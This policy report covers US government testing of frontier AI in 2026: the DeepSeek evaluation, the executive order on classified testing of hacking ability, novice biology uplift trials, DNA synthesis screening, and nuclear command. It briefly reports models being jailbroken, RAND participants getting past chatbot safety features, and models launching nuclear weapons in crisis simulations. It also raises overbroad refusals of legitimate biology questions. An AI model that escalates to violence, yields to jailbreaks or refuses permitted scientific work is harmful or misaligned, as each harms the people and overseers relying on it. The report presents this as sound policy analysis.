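Some claims in the release went further than its evidence. It said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but supported this with a figure for just one American model, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best. It also gave no separate security results for gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison that was open-weight, like DeepSeek's. Those results would have been the most useful comparison for a business that wants to run its own model.

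The difference between 94% and 8% is still far too large to be explained by presentation, so the warning about security was justified. It is less clear that the report changed any decision. Before the tests began, the Action Plan had already told CAISI to assess "adversary" systems, so the results supported an existing policy.

CAISI was still publishing this kind of work in the spring of 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's newest open-weight model was about eight months behind the frontier. An official considering whether to restrict an American model can use that estimate to judge roughly how long a restriction could keep similar abilities out of general circulation. But the estimate averages many skills, and the lag in hacking may be shorter. Britain's cyber agency later estimated the hacking lag at four to six months.

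### How Mythos Preview led to an executive order

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 and decided for itself who could use the model. It did not need a federal licence for this limited release, and it would not have needed one for a full release. This was awkward for an administration that had promised to leave AI developers alone.

A Wall Street Journal story, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says models like Mythos had thrown this hands-off strategy "into disarray". National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been pressing for model evaluations to give security more weight, and the story describes the order that followed as a win for them. CAISI was badly placed to lead the response. In April the White House had asked CAISI's new director, a former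 Anthropic researcher, to resign only days after he started. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The release of Mythos Preview probably did more to bring it about than any particular measurement. The order contains no test score, and the testing it sets up covers only hacking ability. It also provides for a staged release in which selected organisations get a model early to strengthen their defences. This resembles Anthropic's restricted release, except that the government helps choose the recipients. The order does not mention Mythos, however, and Cairncross and Bessent may have wanted something like it anyway.

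A draft from May, which Trump did not sign, would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order allows up to 30. The difference matters to both sides because models improve so quickly. AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If $t$ is the number of months that pass, the length grows by a factor of

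$$2^{t/4.7}$$

This comes to about 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90. A developer that waited 90 days might release a model that competitors had already overtaken. Testers with only 30 days have little time to design new tests for a model too capable for the old ones.

### What section 3 says

The frontier-model section (Section 3) of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set up a testing system. They had to consult several others, including the director of NIST. The section doesn't mention CAISI, although CAISI had been doing this kind of testing for years.

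These agencies must develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The order does not define the threshold. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Read literally, "such a determination" means setting the threshold, and the section does not explicitly state who decides whether a particular model has reached it. The Federation of American Scientists takes the director to have both powers, which is reasonable because the people who run a secret test are the obvious ones to apply its threshold.

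The agencies must also design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The public release may come much later than this early release. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order says that organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which usually can't afford much security of their own, should get help with access to covered models.

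The order also creates a clearinghouse so that early access leads to repairs. Through it, the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

Section 3 does not specify what should happen if the tests go badly. It gives the government no power to block or delay a release, and its last paragraph states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can decline to take part, or take part and then ignore the result. The Congressional Research Service warned that the system could miss important models if big developers stayed out, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

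But the administration has also used compulsion. The same briefing for Congress says the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, but it does not name the model or the legal basis. A developer that knows about this may be more willing to cooperate with a voluntary review, but also more reluctant to let the government find something alarming.

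### CAISI stops publishing assessments

In the week after Trump signed the order, according to the Hindustan Times reprint, administration officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. They also told it to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Journal attributed all this to unnamed "people familiar with the matter". Some of them thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluation, and some officials complained that the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together. CAISI continued to test models for the government.

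Later reporting confirms that CAISI stopped publishing reports, but the explanation still rests on these anonymous accounts. The Associated Press' November story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had ended. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company had its own reasons to prefer CAISI, because national-security officials might judge a model risky and slow its deployment, according to AI analysts who spoke to the Journal.

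Fall resigned as director in July after a few months in the job, and the head of NIST became acting director. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA had a key role in the new programme, though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The order gives the government 30 days with covered models only, so access to "all" models would go beyond it. The request has some logic, because the agency can't tell which models are over the threshold without testing some that turn out to be under it.

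Protect Democracy's Freedom of Information Act lawsuit led to an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office then told the group in writing that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The lawsuit did produce 132 pages, but they revealed only part of the framework.

In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed Executive Order 14434, which directed the executive branch to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, and the Pentagon renamed its own AI office without changing its programmes. The renaming was therefore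 probably not aimed at the centre. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre as industry's main contact for testing.

A possible change in who supervises the centre is more important. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. It cited two former government officials who knew about the discussions and stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. Critics feared that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry, though the story gives no example of a changed finding. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money.

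CAISSI has stopped publishing its own assessments of particular models, which are the most useful part for someone deciding whether to trust a model, but it still helps to publish tests and advice. In October it worked with Scale AI on the published chemistry benchmark DualChem, and a NIST news list includes new CAISSI guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The Associated Press's statement that the centre had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad.

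### The case of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the highest level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, so it was an obvious candidate for the new framework.

OpenAI's decision does not show what the government concluded. OpenAI rated its own model Critical under its own safety rules, while a covered frontier model is one that reaches the classified threshold. Astra seems likely to have reached that threshold, but the order does not link the two categories, and nobody without a security clearance can compare them. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not require the government to announce which models are covered.

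The framework was at most a month old when OpenAI made its announcement, so a full 30-day review under the finished rules would have had to begin almost as soon as they existed. But government testers could have seen Astra through the agreement OpenAI had had with CAISI for two years.

By 19 November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi's *AI #195* listed among that week's new models. Whatever the government may have found in its own tests did not stop OpenAI from continuing the series. A review could still have led OpenAI to strengthen a safeguard or change who got the model first, but without a published record it would be hard to tell such a change from one OpenAI had already planned.

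### Should the tests be secret?

There are good reasons to classify some of this work. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could show criminals which attacks to try with it and which defences it gets past. Rival states could learn what American agencies can detect. Secret test questions are also less likely to end up in a model's training data. And the NSA can use its intelligence on attackers to test models for the abilities those attackers lack. Such a test might involve flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing those would be reckless.

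A joint statement from Cairncross's office, the NSA and CISA on 2 December shows the appeal and drawbacks of this approach. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that American AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. They did not say which systems were affected, which is sensible if attackers could use the information. But they urged industry to upgrade its security faster. A bank that wants to follow this advice can't tell from the statement what to replace first, and independent cryptographers can't check whether the reassurance is right.

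The strongest objection to secrecy is that outsiders can't catch mistakes, which are likely because the methods are still immature. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier tests looked only at the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They could miss a serious error along the way. Other researchers can find and correct such a flaw in a published method, but in a classified one it may go unnoticed until a model does something the test was supposed to predict.

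The NSA's position makes this worse, because its director apparently both sets the standard and applies it. The NSA may also want to use the models it tests. Three days after the order, Trump directed national-security agencies in a memorandum to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. An agency that hopes to use a model has some reason to stay on good terms with its developer, though this doesn't mean that the NSA would skew a result.

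Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter for secret executive decisions overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The order supports his point, since its benchmark covers only hacking. A model that discriminated against job applicants or helped with biological weapons would not become a covered model for that reason.

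The arguments for secrecy are convincing for test questions, working attacks and unfixed flaws, but much weaker for the names of the models tested, the number of runs or a general description of the threshold. CAISI published success rates from its DeepSeek evaluation without explaining how to repeat the attacks, and AISI has done the same with its hacking tests, including those on Astra. An official could defend withholding a particular number, but it is hard to see why the whole framework has to be secret.

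### Independent assessors and the problem of delay

The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the test classified but having an organisation outside the NSA check it. It suggests federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and staff who know AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the federal programme for approving cloud services.

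This would solve part of the problem. The centres would be independent of the AI companies but much less independent of the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. The Pentagon would designate them as assessors and already pays for much of their work, so a centre might hesitate to call a Pentagon benchmark poor. Even so, a second group of experts would probably find errors that the first had missed, although the public still couldn't check either group's work.

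The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This is the easier of its two proposals to accept, because publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about any model. Early access is valuable to a company with competitors, and without published criteria a rejected applicant can't tell whether the government had a good reason.

Industry's main objection is delay. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser, and others in the White House warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever ran it. The Federation admits that an extra assessor would add time but considers the delay manageable because the centres already have contracts and staff. Figures on how long the reviews take would make this easier to judge. If the government normally finishes in ten days, a second assessor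 could fit within the existing 30-day limit, but if it already needs all 30, adding one would mean either a longer wait or a hurried check.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, days after leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with him at the White House. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

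The Force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of excessive regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* relays press accounts that the Force's charter also covers whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. Such a requirement would go further than Executive Order 14409, under which all reporting by developers is voluntary. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

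The Force first met in mid-October. It commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use applications, and risks to the control of models, according to the conservative site RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The study is therefore broader than the classified benchmark. In November the Justice Department created its own task force, which will work with Clayton against fraud and foreign interference involving AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

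Meanwhile the White House accord gives much of the testing to the companies. On 3 December officials met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company promised to have an outside auditor and an internal team checking the safety of its models by the end of the year. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

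These dates are an improvement, because outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to find out what the auditor sees or whether the government learns of it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked in the Associated Press story what role government testing still has if companies evaluate themselves and hire their own evaluators. The Force could answer him in its report, due in about February, but the companies should already have chosen their auditors by then.

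## Biological weapons: measuring how much AI helps a novice

Governments that worry about AI and biological weapons mostly want to know whether AI lets untrained people do harmful biological work that they otherwise could not. Some states and trained scientists can already do such work. Far more people lack the training, so effective help from AI could greatly increase the number of people able to start an outbreak.

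Researchers have tried to measure uplift, meaning how much AI helps a novice develop biological weapons, through knowledge tests, planning exercises and laboratory trials. The largest laboratory trial, published in February 2026, found no significant difference between novices with AI and those without it. By then the leading developers had tightened their safeguards, and later that year the US government tightened its rules on synthetic DNA.

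### Tests of knowledge and of plans

Knowledge tests are the easiest evidence to gather. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Scale AI helped develop, measures background knowledge related to hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and hacking, but leaves out the most dangerous details. A poor score is more informative than a good one, because a model without this knowledge probably can't help much with a weapon, but a model that has it may still be useless to a novice.

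AI systems now commonly score well on tests of biological knowledge. They outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists, and top tech leaders want Congress*. But experts write these questions in technical language that a beginner wouldn't know how to use. A beginner may also fail to notice a wrong answer, or may understand a correct one but be unable to carry out the procedure.

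In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a task a little closer to practical work. They had a model write instructions for common laboratory procedures and used software to grade them. The model could give relevant instructions, but the researchers wanted a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy before drawing firm conclusions.

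Planning exercises test people and models together. The best known is described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, published in January 2024 by RAND, an American research institute. Twelve teams played non-state groups planning a biological attack. Eight had the internet and a language model, and four had only the internet. Each team had up to seven weeks, with a limit of 80 hours per member. Experts scored the plans for feasibility, but nobody assessed how well the teams would have carried them out, as the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* points out.

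The experts' scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two groups. The plans made with a model were slightly less viable, and no team produced a workable plan, according to DailyAI. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

With only twelve teams, however, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that RAND added another team partway through because some of the others were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. Its members had a lot of experience with language models, and its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND inferred that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. One extra team can't show which of its skills made the difference, but its success suggests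 that the ordinary teams could have got more out of the models.

The study is now out of date. It tested models from 2023, and Mouton warned that later models might close the knowledge gap his teams had faced.

### A trial with 153 novices

A laboratory trial can show whether people succeed at the work itself. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many were new to the laboratory work but not to biology.

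The participants had five tasks: measuring out liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together the tasks imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers called growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus the "core" sequence, and completing all three was the trial's main measure of success. Participants received goals but no instructions, and no training except in safety. They chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

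An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course on using AI. The first group could use any frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (software that blocks dangerous answers) switched off. For the other group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of. The people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance, which kept them from later choosing one that made the results look better. These precautions are reassuring because one of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI developers. It had a seat on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design.

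In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence. In the internet group, 5 of 76 (6.6%) did. The ratio of the two success rates is

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76}\approx 0.79$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The observed result slightly favoured the internet group, but it is compatible with models cutting novices' success to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

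Results on the separate tasks were more favorable to AI, with the group that had models succeeding more often in four of the five. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Participants with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

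Models helped least with assembling DNA, which required exact answers. People with models placed orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things, because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. The groups with and without models both named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

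So few participants completed the core sequence that the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They did this after seeing the results, so the analysis is weaker evidence than a planned one. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). A value of 1 would mean no effect, and the researchers put the probability that AI helps at 85.5%.

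### What an official can conclude

The main result was "no significant difference", which means that chance alone could easily have produced a difference like the one observed, but a real effect could have produced it too. Someone who read only that result might wrongly tell a minister that AI doesn't help novices.

How easily a trial can miss a real effect depends on its statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. In the internet group, 5 people completed the core sequence and 71 did not, so the odds of success were 5 to 71. If AI had doubled these odds, the success rate would have been

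$$\frac{2\times 5/71}{1+2\times 5/71}\approx 0.12$$

This is nearly twice the 6.6% that the internet group achieved. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about one time in four. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the work turned out to be harder than they expected.

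The trial is still useful evidence against the more alarming claims, because it makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 made the average novice five or ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task. But it doesn't rule out a moderate increase. To judge whether such an increase matters, an official would also need to know how many people would try and how often they would succeed without AI. In the trial, about one novice in fifteen completed the core sequence with only the internet. This doesn't mean that one in fifteen could make a dangerous virus, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't require anyone to join the tasks into one project.

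The average may also be the wrong figure to use. A government worries less about the typical undergraduate than about an unusually able and persistent person, and 77 people are too few to show much about how AI affects someone so rare.

The other problem is that even the newest models in the trial were no longer new when the results came out. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, six months before the results were released, and participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports later progress on a set of problems from drug research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any model in the trial, earned 58.2% of the available credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5%. These are problems on paper, so the scores don't show that novices would now do better in the lab, but they are a good reason not to assume that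 novices would do as badly as they did in the trial. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

This is a severe case of the evidence dilemma, because a good trial takes longer to run and publish than a model stays at the frontier. The trial is probably most useful as a baseline. A government could pay to repeat the same tasks with current models and more participants, and see whether the gap between the groups had grown.

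### Developers decided on other evidence

Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a weapon, though it had not established this. In July OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent High for biological and chemical risk, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI presented the rating as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

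Neither company could have used the Hong trial, which started after Anthropic's decision and was still running when OpenAI made its own. Both relied on their own tests and on expert judgement. Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, but the result doesn't show that Anthropic was too cautious. The trial could not rule out moderate uplift, and Hong and colleagues note that experts still don't agree on how much help would be meaningful.

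By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which could do far more damage than past catastrophes and would require a more expert group. Anthropic concluded in 2026 that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It then updated the CB-2 threshold in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, so an official who hears that a model is below CB-2 should ask which definition the company used.

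Setting a threshold doesn't guarantee that the safeguards work. According to the same report, as described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the company's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had published in February. The company deserves credit for disclosing this, but outsiders could hardly have found out otherwise.

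In September Anthropic published evidence about a different group of users, scientists whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. It had banned their accounts. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports five such cases. In one, a user wanted help with a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Anthropic said that the cases were evidence of what its models can do, but that it couldn't "assert that [the scientists] intended harm". Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in one 30-day period.

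Anthropic designed the safeguards on Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly to stop novices from copying known weapons. It considered these models far too weak to help a skilled user with dangerous research. Myportal.gr's Greek-language report *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης για την έρευνα βιολογικών όπλων* relays the company's statement that it can't give the same assurance about today's models. If so, a trial with novices no longer covers the whole problem, because a working scientist already has the skills and the laboratory that the participants in Cambridge lacked or had to borrow.

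### DualChem: a test for the government

A government that doesn't want to depend on developers' results needs its own tests. One way to get them is to work with a company, as CAISSI did with Scale on the chemistry benchmark DualChem. The two announced their partnership in February 2025, under a type of agreement that lets the government and a company do research together. According to FedScoop, Scale contributed its experience in building tests and the government chose chemistry as the subject.

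The questions are deliberately ambiguous because earlier tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests, which a well-trained model can detect and refuse. A weapons expert and a medicines expert might both have good reason to ask about the same process. Scale found large differences between how risky the models and experts judged each question to be. The models usually answered even when they identified possible harmful uses. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

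An official could use this result directly, for instance by asking developers to explain how their models decide when to refuse. The accuracy scores, typically about 50%, are harder to use because they don't measure how much a model helps a novice.

Scale says it could build similar tests in any field that officials care about. The government would still depend on a contractor, but that contractor doesn't release the models being tested. CAISI no longer publishes its assessments of particular models, so the public may not learn how the government uses DualChem.

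### Skill, materials and precaution

Sceptics argue that the real barriers to biological weapons are physical skill and materials, which a chatbot can't supply. The Hong trial gives this view considerable support. Participants with some of the world's best models learned most from videos, and nearly all failed to complete the core sequence. A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and buy supplies without attracting attention.

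However, the trial also gives sceptics reason for caution, because hands-on skill may be a lower barrier than many scientists assume, even without AI. Growing cells takes careful handling and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues expected novices to find it difficult, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded.

The precautionary case starts from what could go wrong if officials wait, since an infectious agent can spread far beyond where it is released and nobody can recall it. In June 2026 scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote that there was "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological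 weapons from people who want them. The trial doesn't refute them, because they did not claim that this had already happened.

But precaution also has drawbacks. Anthropic's newer models restrict a wide range of biology questions, so scientists may lose help with legitimate work, such as developing vaccines or detecting outbreaks early. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's contributions to biosecurity deserve at least as much attention as the threat. The precautionary argument is therefore most convincing for measures that place little burden on honest researchers. Of these, controls on materials should also be easier for sceptics to accept.

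### Screening orders of synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders is a measure of this kind. Laboratories routinely buy custom-made DNA from specialised companies. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is before deciding whether to fill the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these companies as one of the few chokepoints between biological know-how on a computer and the ability to use it.

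The idea of screening nucleic acid orders is older than chatbots. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and the industry turned it into its own standards. President Biden's executive order on AI then made screening a condition of federal research funding. The White House released the details in April 2024, in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), and described them as a way to manage the risks of AI. Three months earlier, the RAND study had found no measurable change in risk. Biden had signed the order before that study was published, so measured uplift can't have been the reason for the rule.

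In May 2025 President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In July his administration's AI Action Plan proposed requiring all institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with real enforcement. It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers and that CAISI help evaluate frontier models for biological risks. Hong's participants were still in the laboratory when the plan came out, so the plan too rested on a judgement about where AI was heading.

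The White House issued its new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit that also works on biological threats.) Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with screening software that NIST has verified, verify their customers, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers new benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, which must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years.

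The policy carries out the Action Plan's main proposal on screening and adds penalties that the 2024 framework lacked. Suppliers must report suspicious orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, whereas the plan had proposed that suppliers share information with each other. The rules do not take full effect until October 2027, and NIST's part depends on funding that Congress has not yet provided.

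王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises the views of three biosecurity experts reported in the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also supported the policy, though he thought the 50-nucleotide minimum left a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected that the rules don't cover synthesisers already in use, and that people can modify pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

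The largest gap is that the rules don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A lone novice, the focus of the uplift debate, is unlikely to have a federal grant and so would probably not be covered. The policy may still affect such people indirectly if certified suppliers screen all their customers, but nothing requires suppliers to do so. Buyers could also avoid the rules by using foreign suppliers. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk.

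Uplift evidence probably had little to do with the November policy. Hong and colleagues had published their modest result nine months earlier, and the government tightened the rules anyway. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to national-security concerns in both parties, support from industry and a number of biosecurity incidents. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds the commercial argument that companies meeting US standards would gain an advantage over those that don't. AI companies also give up little by supporting screening, because DNA suppliers bear most of the burden. Screening is still useful against anyone who tries to buy dangerous DNA, with or without a chatbot's help, so a government can require it without first settling the argument about uplift.

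AI matters more to how to screen DNA orders. Most current systems look for sequences that resemble known threats. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that this becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. US standards were due to shift from resemblance to function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that, the promised guidance had still not appeared, according to Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*. NIST now has to write the standards, and the studies of novices can't help it much because they did not test whether AI can disguise a dangerous sequence.

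Only Congress can extend screening to every gene synthesis provider. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require it, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains, and the House has its own bill. In November NTI urged Congress to merge the bills and pass the result early in 2027. NTI also wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences, which would give the government direct evidence on whether the software can catch them.

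## Nuclear command: crisis simulations with language models and pledges of human control

Nuclear command is the chain of people and equipment through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of the decision (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). Since 2024, researchers have also had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, lead imaginary states in simulated crises, and some of these models launched nuclear weapons. The first promises predate these experiments. It is unclear how far the promises cover the more likely danger that AI will influence what a human leader sees and believes.

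### Where AI could enter

AI could enter this chain at several points. Software could search radar and satellite signals for signs of a launch. Analysts could use a language model to summarise reports on an adversary's forces, and military staff could use one to draft options for the leader. AI could also help manage the networks that carry orders. US policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped Congress develop the policy.

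The experiments come closest to testing language models as advisers. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) report in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that the Pentagon was testing five language models for military planning in July 2023. An Air Force colonel on the project said the military could deploy one "in the very near term". A planning tool can shape the options that reach a leader considering the use of nuclear weapons, even though it is not part of nuclear command.

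Faster analysis of warning data could calm a crisis by giving leaders more time to decide, or make it worse by exposing an adversary's hidden launchers. AI could also check a warning against other evidence, such as whether the adversary's bombers and submarines are moving as they would before an attack. But if one side uses AI to decide faster, the other may feel it has to hurry too.

False alarms are a problem even for very accurate systems, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that one suspicious signal in a million comes from a real attack, and that a system detects 99.9% of real attacks and wrongly reports 0.1% of harmless signals. The chance that any given alarm is real is then

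$$\frac{0.999\times 10^{-6}}{0.999\times 10^{-6}+0.001\times(1-10^{-6})}\approx 0.001$$

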